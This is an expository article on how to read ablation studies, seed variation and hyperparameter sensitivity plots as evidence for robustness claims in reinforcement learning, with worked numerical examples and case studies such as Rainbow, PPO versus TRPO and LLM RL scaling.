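# Reading Ablations and Hyperparameter Sweeps as Evidence of Robustness in Reinforcement Learning

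## What it means to call a reinforcement learning method robust

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The agent acts on an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a real machine. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, and it gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward.

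Researchers who propose a new reinforcement learning method usually support it with two experiments. In an ablation, they remove parts of the method and retrain to see what changes. In a hyperparameter sweep, they vary values chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the agent. If the results hold up, the paper tends to call the method robust. The word "robust" can refer to at least five different claims, and an experiment that supports one may provide no evidence for another.

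### What happens in a run

Jordan (2023) uses a robot vacuum cleaner as an example in *Rigorous Experimentation for Reinforcement Learning*. The robot reads its sensors, decides where to drive, and receives a reward, such as the amount of dirt it picked up in the last second. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish, and the return is the total reward over an episode. A run is one complete training of an agent from a fresh start, usually over many episodes.

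A run is usually shown as a learning curve, which plots return against the amount of experience. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) follows a single agent through a small maze. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, and each extra step reduces its value by one per cent. In its first episode the agent reached the goal in under 200 steps, for a return just below 0.2. The second took so long that the return was effectively zero. By the end, the agent reliably reached the goal in 15 to 17 steps, for a return of about 0.85, close to the best possible. The average return over the whole curve was 0.83. That average combines speed of learning with final skill, so it is a different measure from the return at the end of the curve alone.

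### Why two runs of the same code differ

Patterson and colleagues sort the causes into nature and nurture. Nature is the agent's starting point. A neural network begins with random weights, so two agents differ before either has seen any data. Nurture is the agent's stream of experience, which varies because the environment may involve chance and the agent takes some random actions to explore. Most machine learning uses a fixed dataset, but a reinforcement learning agent produces its own data as it learns. An unlucky early action therefore changes what the agent sees next, and so what it learns and does afterward.

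Computers generate random numbers with a formula that starts from one number, the seed. In principle, the same seed gives the same run. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) built a drone simulator for which this is true. They trained an agent to hover in five separate runs with the same seed, and got identical networks at every checkpoint and the same final return of 18.43. Five runs with different seeds had an average final return of 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27.

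In ordinary set-ups, fixing the seed may not make a run repeatable. In *Beyond Model Capacity*, Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026) trained an agent to pick Taiwanese shares, and repeated runs with the same configuration, seed and device ended anywhere from 83 percentage points below a passive benchmark to 307 above it. That spread was 70% of the range they saw across a hundred different seeds. The seed fixed the initial weights exactly, but not the order in which the graphics processor carried out its arithmetic, which affects rounding. They suggest, though they did not measure this, that a difference in the last digits of a score changes which shares the agent buys, and so changes the next batch of training data.

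Even perfect repeatability would be weak evidence of robustness. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that fixing the seed does not show whether the algorithm would do well with another one.

### Species and subspecies

It also matters whether the claim is about an agent, a fully specified algorithm, or an algorithm with some hyperparameters still open. Patterson and colleagues compare an agent to an individual rat in a maze. A fully specified algorithm, which has every hyperparameter set, corresponds to a subspecies such as the common lab rat, *Rattus norvegicus domestica*, whose members differ but have a lot in common. An algorithm with some hyperparameters still open is like the whole species, *Rattus norvegicus*.

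Papers often train a method at one setting (one complete choice of hyperparameter values) and then call the method itself robust. The runs are evidence about that setting, but the claim is about the method in general. To close this gap, Jordan proposes the complete algorithm, which includes a procedure for choosing its own hyperparameters. The procedure can be as crude as drawing them at random. Some draws will produce terrible runs, and Jordan counts these as a fair measure of the algorithm because they show that nobody yet knows how to set it automatically.

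### Scores, intervals and the interquartile mean

Returns from different environments come in different units, so researchers rescale them before averaging. In Atari games the convention gives a random agent 0 and an average human 1:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

If random play earns 200 points, a human 1,200 and the agent 900, the agent's normalised score is 700/1,000 = 0.70.

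Suppose now that eight runs of one setting end with normalised scores of 0.10, 0.70, 0.74, 0.76, 0.78, 0.80, 0.84 and 0.88 (invented figures). The mean is 0.70. With eight other seeds it would have come out differently, and a confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. The usual formula, which Patterson and colleagues give, is

$$\text{mean} \pm t \times \frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

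where $n$ is the number of runs and $t$ is a multiplier that grows as $n$ shrinks. The standard deviation here is 0.249, and for eight runs and 95% confidence $t$ is 2.365, which gives 0.70 ± 0.21, or roughly 0.49 to 0.91. If someone repeated the whole experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean.

Many papers, including *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026), use 1.96 for the multiplier, which is fine for large samples. But three to ten runs is common in the field, and for three runs the correct value is 4.303, so using 1.96 makes the interval less than half as wide as it should be. The formula also assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which the lone 0.10 makes doubtful. The bootstrap avoids this assumption. It draws eight scores from the eight with replacement, takes their mean, repeats this thousands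 of times, and uses the range that holds the middle 95% of the means. Its weakness is that it can only resample the existing runs.

An interval around the mean shows how precisely the mean has been estimated, not how much runs vary. With 800 runs of the same spread, the interval above would shrink to about 0.02 on either side, but one run in eight would still score 0.10. The spread matters more to someone who plans to train a single agent. In that case, Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals, which estimate the range that contains a chosen share, such as 90%, of the agents an algorithm produces.

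The interquartile mean (IQM) is the average of the middle half of the scores. Dropping the two lowest and two highest of the eight scores leaves 0.74, 0.76, 0.78 and 0.80, for an IQM of 0.77. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it for results that cover many environments, with all runs pooled, because one outlying game can distort an ordinary mean. For instance, two well-known Atari agents have normalised scores above 50 on the game James Bond, which alone adds about 0.9 to an average over 55 games. The IQM is riskier on a single environment. In the eight-run example, it is higher than the mean because it discards the failed run, which may be what a study of reliability is looking for.

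### Showing that it can work, and finding out how often

One run is enough to show that something is possible. Patterson and colleagues call such work a demonstration. They value early demonstrations like the backgammon program TD-Gammon, which showed what reinforcement learning could do without making strong scientific claims. A scientific study, as they define it, starts from a falsifiable hypothesis and controls for other explanations. They see problems when people confuse the two.

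A method can produce a spectacular result without being robust. Lin and colleagues trained a hundred share-picking agents, one of which returned 2,222% over a test period in which buying and holding all the shares returned 240%. A paper about that agent alone could truthfully report its success, but the median agent returned 190%, and only 29 of the hundred beat buy-and-hold.

Few authors would pick a single run so blatantly, but milder forms of selective reporting get into ordinary benchmarks. Some papers report the best score an agent reached at any point in training, while others report the score at the end. Agarwal and colleagues found that this difference had put CURL ahead of an older method, DER, on a benchmark of 26 Atari games. When they scored both methods the same way, the evidence strongly favoured DER.

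Jordan argues that even a well-run comparison can show which algorithm did well but not why, and therefore prefers controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. Knowing why matters for a claim of robustness because it is the best guide to where the algorithm will stop performing well.

### Five claims under one word

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define robustness as a relation in which a target stays stable, up to a stated tolerance, when a modifier changes within a stated range. "The method is robust" leaves most of these terms unspecified, whereas "Mean final return falls by less than 10% when the learning rate varies between 0.0001 and 0.001" specifies all four, so someone can check it.

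In reinforcement learning the target is usually the return. The modifier can be any of five things:

| The method works... | What changes | Experiment that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| across seeds | The seed, with setting and environment held constant | Many runs of one setting, with their spread and the share of failures |
| across settings | Hyperparameter values | A sweep, with several runs at each setting |
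| without some components | Parts of the method | An ablation, with several runs for each version |
| across environments | The task on which the agent trains | Training on many environments, with a stated rule for tuning |
| under changed conditions after training | The world in which the finished agent acts | Tests of a frozen policy under disturbances or in altered surroundings |

A method can be robust to one kind of variation but not to others. For example, it can give nearly the same return with every seed at one learning rate and learn nothing at double that rate. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, note that "variation across runs" can reflect seeds, implementation details or hyperparameters, depending on what the experimenter lets vary. They also measure how much performance fluctuates during a run and how much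 a finished policy varies from one episode to the next, neither of which appears in a table of final scores.

This last kind is easy to confuse with steadiness across training seeds. *StructRL* (2026), which presents a method for training robot-control models, reports three evaluation runs with different seeds and calls its gains robust. On one base model the success rate was 49.2%, 7.1 points above the strongest rival. Repeating an evaluation guards against a lucky test result, but the training must also be repeated to guard against a lucky training run.

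Testing robustness to disturbances after training requires another experimental design. The software library *RoAd-RL* (2026) automates one version. In its example, an agent for a lunar-landing game faces deliberate perturbations of size 0, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05, with three seeds for each size. A sweep of learning rates gives no information about how the agent will perform in that test.

### From two tables to one adjective

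Here is an ablation table for an invented method with three components: a bonus reward for visiting unfamiliar states, rescaling of the agent's inputs, and a cap on the size of each update. The table shows mean normalised scores on one environment.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.80 |
| Without exploration bonus | 0.55 |
| Without input rescaling | 0.72 |
| Without update cap | 0.78 |

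When removing any one component lowers the score but never makes the method collapse, readers usually conclude that every component helps and that the method does not depend on any one of them. These conclusions are in tension, because a large drop is good evidence that a component matters and therefore also evidence that the method is sensitive to its removal. The table also has no row with two components removed, so it cannot reveal an interaction between them.

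A sensitivity curve plots the score against the values of one hyperparameter. For the same invented method and its learning rate, the points might be:

| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.42 |

The score stays within 0.09 of its best as the hyperparameter varies thirtyfold, from 0.0001 to 0.003. Patterson and colleagues say that if the curve in such a plot is reasonably flat over a wide range, people conclude that the algorithm is insensitive to the hyperparameter and that a practical value should not be hard to choose. They add that insensitivity is difficult to show convincingly, because doing so requires many values, many runs and possibly several environments.

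Published checks are often much smaller. *Grounding-Aware Judge Reward Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026), which trains a model to spot fake faces, tries to rule out "a lucky hyper-parameter or a favorable seed". Its sweep includes four alternatives to the chosen setting, two with different learning rates and two with different weights on a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. On the hardest dataset, the error rate was 0.409 at the chosen setting and between 0.411 and 0.432 at the alternatives. The run with the lower learning rate also had a longer training budget, so it does not isolate the effect of the learning rate. Only the chosen setting was tested on multiple seeds, three in total. These results are reasonable evidence that performance is not highly sensitive to the learning rate within a fourfold range. They are weak evidence that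 performance is stable across seeds at the chosen setting, and they provide no evidence about seeds at the other settings.

Researchers who call a method robust based on experiments like these usually reason that, because the score changed little when they removed a part or changed a value, the method will work reliably when other people train it. Those people will use new seeds and often a new task, and they may not repeat the tuning that produced the chosen setting.

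## What removing a component measures

An ablation compares two versions of a method that differ in one component, and the gap between their scores is that component's measured contribution. The gap also depends on which other components were present, whether anyone retuned the settings afterward, what else changed along with the component, and how long training ran.

Researchers run ablations partly because reviewers expect them. Abramovich and Chechik (2025) found in *AblationBench* that nearly half of the papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, between 2023 and 2025 had at least one review that mentioned ablations. They also counted 230 ablations in 83 machine learning papers, of which 41% removed a component and 59% modified one.

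### Removing, adding, replacing and trying every combination

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) describes the usual designs. A leave-one-out ablation starts from the full method, removes one component, retrains, and puts the component back before removing the next. An add-one-in ablation starts from a plain baseline and adds components one after another, so the gains accumulate. A component swap replaces a part with a simpler or off-the-shelf alternative.

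A part that the agent cannot run without, such as its neural network, can only be swapped for another. The result then depends on the substitute, and a weak substitute makes the original look valuable. In a results table, "without our network" usually means "with a different network", and the reader needs to know which one.

A full factorial design trains every combination of components, which makes $2^k$ versions if each of $k$ components can be on or off. A method with six components needs 64 versions for a full factorial but only seven for leave-one-out, counting the full method. The extra versions show how each component's effect depends on which others are present.

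### How a gain of 25 can appear as losses of 3 and 5

Suppose a method has two components, A and B, and the four possible versions have these average scores (invented figures):

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 40 | 62 |
| With A | 60 | 65 |

A leave-one-out table can understate how much components matter. For example, A and B might together raise a score from 40 to 65, while removing only A lowers it by 3 points and removing only B lowers it by 5. The drops are small because either component alone provides most of the 25-point gain.

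In an add-one-in table for the same method, each component's credit depends on the order in which the components are added. Adding A first credits A with 20 points and B with 5, while adding B first credits B with 22 and A with 3. A paper can therefore make either component look like the main idea with accurate numbers.

The main effect of a component is the average change from adding it, taken over all combinations of the other components. For A this is the average of 20 and 3, or 11.5. For B it is the average of 22 and 5, or 13.5. The interaction is the amount by which the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects:

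$$\text{interaction} = (65 - 40) - (60 - 40) - (62 - 40) = 25 - 20 - 22 = -17$$

A negative interaction means that the components overlap. (Some statistics textbooks divide this number by two, so it is worth checking the definition before comparing papers.)

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the total gain among the components by averaging each one's contribution over every order of adding them. Here there are only two orders, so the shares equal the main effects, 11.5 and 13.5, which sum to the total gain of 25. With three or more components, the two measures can differ because the main effect gives equal weight to every combination of the other components, whereas the Shapley value gives equal weight to every position in the order. The main effects may then not add up to the total gain.

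Now suppose that the baseline scores 40, A alone 41, B alone 40, and both together 65. Removing A lowers the score by 25 and removing B lowers it by 24, so the losses sum to 49, although the total gain is only 25. The interaction is 25 − 1 − 0 = +24, because each component is nearly useless without the other. The Shapley shares are 13 for A and 12 for B, close to those in the first example. The leave-one-out losses show a difference between the methods that the Shapley shares do not: an engineer could drop either component from the first method with little loss in score, but could drop neither from the second.

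If a paper also reports the score with all the listed components removed, readers can quickly check for interactions by adding up the leave-one-out losses and subtracting the total gain. For two components, the result is exactly the interaction, which is 8 − 25 = −17 in the first example and 49 − 25 = +24 in the second. For three or more, the result combines all the interactions, but a large gap still shows that the losses cannot be read as separate contributions. In the invented ablation table in the previous section, the losses were 0.25, 0.08 and 0.02, for a sum of 0.35. They would account for the whole gain if the stripped-down method scored 0.45, but for only half of it if that method scored 0.10.

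### Rainbow and the case for leave-one-out

A well-known ablation in reinforcement learning comes from *Rainbow* (Hessel et al., 2017). The paper combined six published improvements to DQN, an earlier agent that uses a neural network to predict the return each action would lead to. It trained the resulting agent, also called Rainbow, on 57 Atari games, and then removed the improvements one at a time.

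Removing prioritised replay or multi-step learning hurt performance the most. Prioritised replay makes the agent practise more on past experiences whose outcomes it predicted badly, and multi-step learning lets it learn from several consecutive rewards at once. Removing double Q-learning, a correction for the tendency to overestimate returns, made little difference to the median score, although the effect varied from game to game.

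Double Q-learning may still be useful despite that small loss. Rainbow also uses distributional learning, in which the agent predicts a range of possible returns instead of only their average. Rainbow's version keeps those predictions within fixed limits. Hessel and colleagues suggest that these limits may already reduce overestimates and so mask the benefit of double Q-learning. If so, this is a real case of the overlap in the first worked example. Testing the idea would require removing both components at once, which a leave-one-out design does not do.

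The Rainbow ablations leave out most combinations of the agent's six components because testing them all would take too much computing time. *Revisiting Rainbow* (Obando-Ceron and Castro, 2020) estimates that one run on one Atari game takes about five days on a graphics processor. At five runs for each of the 57 games, testing one version of the agent takes 34,200 hours. At that rate, the full agent and its six leave-one-out variants would take about 239,000 hours, and all 64 combinations would take nearly 2.2 million hours, or about 250 years on one processor.

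Leave-one-out is also useful to someone who already has the full method, finds component A slow or awkward to maintain, and wants to know how much performance they would lose by dropping it. In the first worked example they would lose 3 points, and how A performs without B is irrelevant to that decision. This result covers only one removal, though. Once A is gone, removing B lowers performance by 22 points instead of 5, so anyone who wants to simplify a method should drop one component, rerun the ablation on what remains, and only then consider dropping another.

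Obando-Ceron and Castro avoided most of the computation by using smaller tasks. On four simple control problems, even the slowest agent trained in under two hours on an ordinary processor. On five miniature Atari games, an agent took 12 to 14 hours on a graphics processor. This let them both add each improvement to DQN and remove each from Rainbow, with a search over learning rates for each. They averaged over 100 runs on the control problems and 10 on the miniature games. Combining all the components still gave the best agent overall. But adding only distributional learning to DQN could hurt performance, for example on Acrobot, a swinging-pendulum task, and on miniature Freeway. Removing it from Rainbow sometimes helped, as on MountainCar and miniature Seaquest.

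Obando-Ceron and Castro also changed DQN's loss function, which the original ablation had left alone. DQN usually trains with the Huber loss, which gives less weight to very large errors. When they replaced it with ordinary squared error, DQN improved greatly on all of these small tasks and sometimes beat the full Rainbow agent. An ablation gives no information about the parts that every version shares, and one of those may matter more than any component it removes.

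### A real two-by-two table

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) reports results from which interactions can be calculated. It compares TRPO and PPO, two methods that try to prevent any one update from changing the policy too much. TRPO enforces an explicit limit on the change. PPO, its simpler successor, uses clipping, which removes the incentive to raise or lower an action's probability beyond a set ratio.

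The standard PPO code also contained nine details that the PPO paper barely described or did not mention, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate over time. Engstrom and colleagues trained all 16 combinations of four of these details on two simulated walking robots, with five seeds each and the learning rate tuned separately for each combination. Reward scaling, the learning-rate schedule and the method for setting the network's initial weights all had significant effects.

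They then trained both methods with and without the details, using at least 80 agents for each average. The table below shows how much adding the details increased each method's return, and the interaction calculated from those increases. The margins combine the four published 95% intervals as if they were independent.

| Simulated robot | Gain from details, PPO | Gain from details, TRPO | Interaction |
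|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 557 | 259 | +298 ± 219 |
| Hopper | 371 | 423 | −52 ± 221 |
| Humanoid | 132 | 444 | −312 ± 60 |

Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the details often contribute much more than the choice between PPO and TRPO, and the table supports this. They also write that, once the details are fixed, the choice of method does not seem to have a significant impact. The Humanoid results are hard to reconcile with that second claim, since PPO beats TRPO by 674 to 586 without the details but loses by 806 to 1,030 with them. A paper that tested only one of these conditions would have reported a clear winner, and the winner would have depended on code that the paper might not have described.

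PPO used the details from the standard code, but the researchers searched for the best combination for TRPO and added a schedule of their own, so some of TRPO's lead on Humanoid may come from that extra search. Even with 80 agents per average, the interaction on Hopper is indistinguishable from zero. An interaction combines the errors of four averages, so its margin of error is about 1.4 times as wide as that of a difference between two equally uncertain averages.

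### Retuning after a removal

Researchers usually choose a method's settings with all its components in place. When they remove a component and keep those settings, the result reflects both the missing component and any mismatch between the old settings and the remaining method.

In the first worked example, the version without A scored 62. Suppose it did so after someone retuned its learning rate, and that it scored only 45 at the full method's learning rate. The full method scores 65, so an ablation without retuning would show a loss of 20 points. Only 3 of those points came from removing A, and the other 17 came from using a learning rate that didn't suit the version without it. A might, for example, cap the size of each update, which makes a high learning rate safe. Without the cap, the same learning rate makes training unstable, and lowering it restores most of the score.

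Engstrom and colleagues removed clipping, widely regarded as PPO's key innovation, and searched again for good settings. The policy learning rates they found were 5 to 7.5 times lower than those for ordinary PPO. After retuning, the version without clipping averaged 831 on Humanoid (PPO averaged 806), 2,371 on Hopper (PPO 2,513) and 2,867 on Walker2d (PPO 3,292). They say that it often matches PPO, which is fair for Humanoid and roughly fair for Hopper, but on Walker2d it was 13% behind and the intervals did not overlap. They do not report how the version without clipping performed at PPO's original learning rates, so we can't tell how much of the loss retuning recovered.

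Retuning can also bias the comparison in favor of the version without the component. PPO used a standard configuration of the code-level details, while the search for the version without clipping tuned them. A fair test would try the same number of settings for both versions, then rerun the best settings with new seeds, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck.

The 20-point loss is still the correct answer for a user who deletes A and changes nothing else. It may even reflect A's main benefit, if A lets the method work at learning rates where it would otherwise fail. That benefit matters to someone who trains with the default setting, though perhaps not to someone who always has time to tune. A paper that reports both 45 and 62 is useful to both readers, but only the 62 supports a claim that A adds little once the settings are tuned.

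### What else leaves with the component

Removing a component can change the size of the network, the amount of computation, or the effective size of each update. Clark, Towers and colleagues (2025) added six further improvements to Rainbow in *Beyond The Rainbow* to make an agent called BTR. They tested versions of BTR with components removed on five Atari games chosen to represent the larger set, using four seeds for each version.

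Replacing DQN's three-layer neural network with a larger one called Impala had the biggest effect, raising the interquartile mean (IQM) by 142%. Impala has a different architecture and many more layers, so this comparison cannot separate the benefit of its design from that of its size. Isolating the effect of the design would require testing a plain network of similar size. Impala also does not account for all of BTR's score, since Rainbow with Impala but without the other additions had an IQM of 6.3, against 7.7 for BTR. Measuring how Impala interacts with the other additions would also require plain Rainbow's score on the same five games.

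Removing vectorisation, which lets the agent play 64 copies of a game in parallel, raised the score but also increased training time by 328%. Without vectorisation, the agent updates its network far more often and learns from smaller batches of experience, either of which could explain the improvement. Clark and colleagues kept vectorisation because they wanted an agent that trains on a desktop computer in under 12 hours. Removing the maxpooling layer also raised the score, but they kept it because it cuts the number of values the network has to learn by 77%. The ablation scores alone would have been a poor guide to whether either component belonged in the method.

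Changes in effective step size are harder to spot because the learning rate in the configuration file stays the same. Suppose a component divides all rewards by 10. In a simple policy-gradient method, removing it makes each update ten times larger, which has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by ten. Adam, the most common optimiser, adjusts for the overall scale of the updates and cancels most of this effect. But removing the component also makes any other term in the objective, such as a bonus for trying varied actions, ten times weaker relative to the reward, and Adam does not correct for that.

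Researchers can check for these side effects by reporting the number of learned parameters, the number of updates and the training time for every version. If one of these differs a lot between versions, they can add a control that keeps it the same, such as a version without vectorisation that performs as many updates as the original.

### Between one at a time and every combination

When a full factorial is too expensive, researchers can train a planned subset of the combinations, called a fractional factorial. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used one outside reinforcement learning, in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, to test a system that helps a coding agent write input files for scientific simulators. The system has four optional parts: document search, a validity check when the agent tries to finish, a validity checker the agent can call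 while working, and a memory of useful conventions. The full factorial has 16 versions, and they ran the eight in which an even number of parts was switched on.

Each part is present in four of the eight versions and absent from the other four, so its main effect is the difference between two averages of four. The versions with document search scored 0.885, 0.857, 0.893 and 0.885, an average of 0.880. Those without it scored 0.910, 0.919, 0.921 and 0.917, an average of 0.917, so search lowered the score by 0.037. The other three main effects were about 0.01 or smaller. Each main effect is calculated from all eight versions, which uses the runs more efficiently than leave-one-out does.

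Because the design leaves out some versions, it can separate main effects from interactions between two parts, but it cannot separate all of those interactions from each other. The estimated interaction is −0.02 both for document search with the finishing check and for the callable checker with the memory, because both calculations add and subtract the same eight scores in the same way. To find out which pair is responsible, the researcher has to run more of the missing versions.

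Reinforcement learning methods can have far more than four choices. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) identified more than 50 in PPO and related methods, and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots to study them. Even with only two options per choice, the full factorial would have more than a thousand trillion versions.

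Drawing all the choices at random did not work either, because almost none of the agents learned. One bad value can ruin a run, and the chance of avoiding every bad value shrinks quickly as choices are added. If each of 50 choices had a one-in-five chance of ruining training, only about one random combination in 70,000 would escape. Andrychowicz and colleagues instead sorted the choices into eight groups, putting together those they expected to interact, such as everything to do with the network's design. In each experiment they randomised one group and held the rest at values known to work. They included the learning rate in every group because they suspected it interacts with almost every other choice.

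To account for retuning, they also looked at the 95th percentile of scores among all the combinations that included each option. This approximates how well the option would do after tuning the rest of the group with about 20 random attempts. An option that needs an unusual learning rate can still do well on this measure, although it would fail an ablation that fixed the learning rate in advance.

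Starting with smaller weights in the last layer of the policy network, a choice that papers rarely mention, had one of the largest effects, raising performance on Humanoid by 66%. Clipping the value loss, which is part of the standard PPO code, hurt performance at every threshold tested. The study's approach may miss interactions between choices in different groups. Its results also apply around the base configuration it started from, which was close to a common version of PPO.

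### Faster learning or a better final agent

A component can help an agent learn faster, reach a higher final score, or both. A researcher who measures the score at only one point in training cannot tell which of these effects the component has.

In the *Rainbow* study, removing distributional learning made no visible difference for the first 40 million frames, after which the agent without it began to fall behind. Rainbow trained for 200 million frames, so an ablation stopped after a fifth of the training would have shown no effect. Andrychowicz and colleagues averaged the scores from regular tests throughout training, which deliberately gives more credit to agents that learn quickly. On that measure, a component that only speeds up learning could be mistaken for one that improves the final policy.

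The difference has become especially important for language models, where developers use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning and each run can be very expensive. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) treats speed and final performance as separate quantities. Its researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and fitted a curve to its reward as training went on. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose current version covers this work, gives the formula:

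$$r_C = r_0 + (A - r_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the amount of computation so far, $r_C$ is the reward at that point and $r_0$ is the reward at the start. $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed to reach half of the total gain, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises.

An invented example shows how a short ablation can mislead. Suppose a method starts at 0.20 with or without one of its components, and $B = 1$ in both cases. The full method has a ceiling of 0.70 and gets halfway from its starting score to that ceiling after 4,000 processor-hours. Without the component, the ceiling is only 0.60, but the method gets halfway after 2,000 hours. After 4,000 hours, the full method scores 0.45 and the reduced version 0.47, so the component appears to hurt performance. After 16,000 hours, the scores are 0.60 and 0.56, so it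 appears to help. The component raises the ceiling by 0.10, which is more than the difference in scores at either point.

According to the survey, larger batches and longer answers during training both raise the performance ceiling but make learning less efficient at first. A developer who compared batch sizes in short runs would therefore tend to pick one that is too small for a long run.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* first compared individual design choices over 3,500 to 4,000 processor-hours, partly because some choices became unstable in longer runs. It then combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL and ran leave-one-out tests on it for 16,000 processor-hours each. For each test, it fitted a curve to the first 8,000 hours and checked whether the curve predicted the rest. This guards against the crossing in the invented example, provided that the curve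 keeps its shape. It is a much better use of leave-one-out runs than comparing only final scores, although few teams have enough compute to run many seeds of each variant for this long.

Work on language models also shows how much a component's value can vary with the rest of the set-up. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) tests popular techniques in isolation, within one code base, on data of varying difficulty and on models of different sizes and architectures. It gives guidelines for choosing techniques to suit particular set-ups instead of a single ranking, and proposes Lite PPO, which adds just two techniques to the ordinary PPO loss. Isolated tests measure what a technique adds to a simple method, while a leave-one-out test on ScaleRL measures what it adds to a recipe that already contains many others, so neither test can replace the other.

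### Why neither a small loss nor a large one establishes reliability

A well-run ablation supports a claim such as "in this method, at these settings, on these tasks and with this much training, component A adds 3 points." Krishnamachari warns that it does not show that A would help on another benchmark, that the components are independent, or that nothing else could go. He also recommends testing each version under the same conditions and with the same seeds as the main result, since researchers often run ablations on a single seed. (Comparing many components also raises the odds that one will appear to matter by chance.)

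If removing a component hurts performance only slightly, the method can tolerate losing that one component, but this is rarely the change that other people make when they train it. The loss may also be small because another component does some of the same work. This happens in the first worked example, where the method would lose 25 points if both components failed on a new task.

An average can also hide an effect that matters for reliability. Suppose eight runs of the full method all score 0.65. Without component A, seven runs score 0.74 and one scores 0.02. Both averages are 0.65, so the ablation table shows no loss from removing A. Yet A made the ordinary runs slightly worse and prevented a failure, so someone training a single agent for a real machine might want to keep it.

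A large drop in score when a component is removed shows that the method depends on that component, but not how often the full method succeeds. A method that fails in one run out of four can still lose half its average score when a component is removed. The dependence can also be a weakness. If removing a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states cuts the score from 0.80 to 0.30, the method will probably struggle on tasks where that bonus misdirects the agent, such as a game with endless random scenery, so those tasks should be tested next.

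Sometimes a component lowers the usual score but improves another kind of robustness, such as robustness to random actions. Clark and colleagues tested trained agents on the Atari game Phoenix, with three seeds for each version. Under normal play, BTR scored 330,000 and the version without maxpooling scored 406,000. When they forced the agents to take a random action 1% of the time, BTR scored 194,000 and the version without maxpooling scored 171,000.

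## How to read a hyperparameter sensitivity plot

People usually read a flat sensitivity curve as a sign that a method is easy to tune. Patterson and colleagues add that people expect tuning to be hard if performance changes a lot within a narrow range. But the curve's shape also depends on the range, the grid and the number of runs, so the same method can look robust in one plot and sensitive in another.

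### Six checks before looking at the shape

It helps to first check which range of values the plot covers and why that range was chosen. A useful range covers the values other people might plausibly try, such as those in published work on similar tasks. Testing only half and double the default shows what happens when someone who already knows the default gets it slightly wrong. A range can also be too wide. Patterson and colleagues warn that a rival method may look sensitive only because someone tested it with unreasonable values.

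The next things to check are the number of values and their spacing. Learning rates should be spaced by a constant multiple, and Patterson and colleagues mention powers of 2 as a common choice. If ten learning rates were evenly spaced from 0.0001 to 0.01, nine would be above 0.001, leaving only one in the lower half of a logarithmic axis. The discount factor, which sets how much the agent values later rewards, needs a different scale. Values of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 look close together, but they correspond to looking roughly 10, 100 and 1,000 steps ahead.

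The number of runs per point determines how small a drop a reader can detect. Suppose scores at each hyperparameter value have a standard deviation of 0.10. With three runs per point, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two points is about ±0.23, so the curve could look level despite a real drop of 0.2. With 30 runs per point, the interval is about ±0.05.

The next thing to check is which other hyperparameters the experimenters held fixed, and at which values. The curve for one hyperparameter can change shape when the others are set differently. If the sweep used different settings for them than the main results did, the curve doesn't describe the method in the main results. Patterson and colleagues suggest drawing the other hyperparameters at random for each run instead, an idea borrowed from randomised trials. The curve then shows the effect of one hyperparameter for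 a user who doesn't know how to set the rest.

The vertical axis also needs attention, because it may show the final return or the average over training, for one task or for several. Scores can also be stable because they are all bad. *Sample-Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Off-Policy Critics* (2019) measured how much the total reward on a lunar-landing game differed between randomly chosen settings. DQN with prioritised replay had the lowest sensitivity of six algorithms, at 930, compared with 1,167 for BDPI, the paper's own method, and 2,452 for PPO. But the DQN variants looked robust only because they did equally badly at every setting. More than a third of the BDPI settings beat the best setting of any other algorithm.

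Finally, it matters whether the experimenters chose the range before they saw the results. It is good practice to widen a range when the best value lies at its end, but not to drop a value because it did badly. The finished plot looks the same as if nobody had tried the dropped value, so a reader can detect the omission only from a plan written in advance or a complete list of the values tried.

### Hills, spikes and edges

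Patterson and colleagues illustrate three shapes and recommend the one in which performance changes smoothly and the curve bends on both sides of the best value, like a bowl (or a hill, if the vertical axis is return, where higher is better). The experimenter has found the good region and tested enough points in it to show its width.

The second shape is a sharp V, or a spike if higher is better. It may mean that the method works only at one value, or it may come from a coarse grid. Suppose a method scores 0.30, 0.80 and 0.25 at learning rates of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01. The plot joins these points with straight lines and shows a narrow peak. If further runs at 0.0003 and 0.003 score 0.78 and 0.77, the peak becomes a plateau that covers a tenfold range. If they score 0.45 and 0.40, the method is sensitive to the learning rate. The original three points fit both cases, so distinguishing them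 requires testing more values near the peak.

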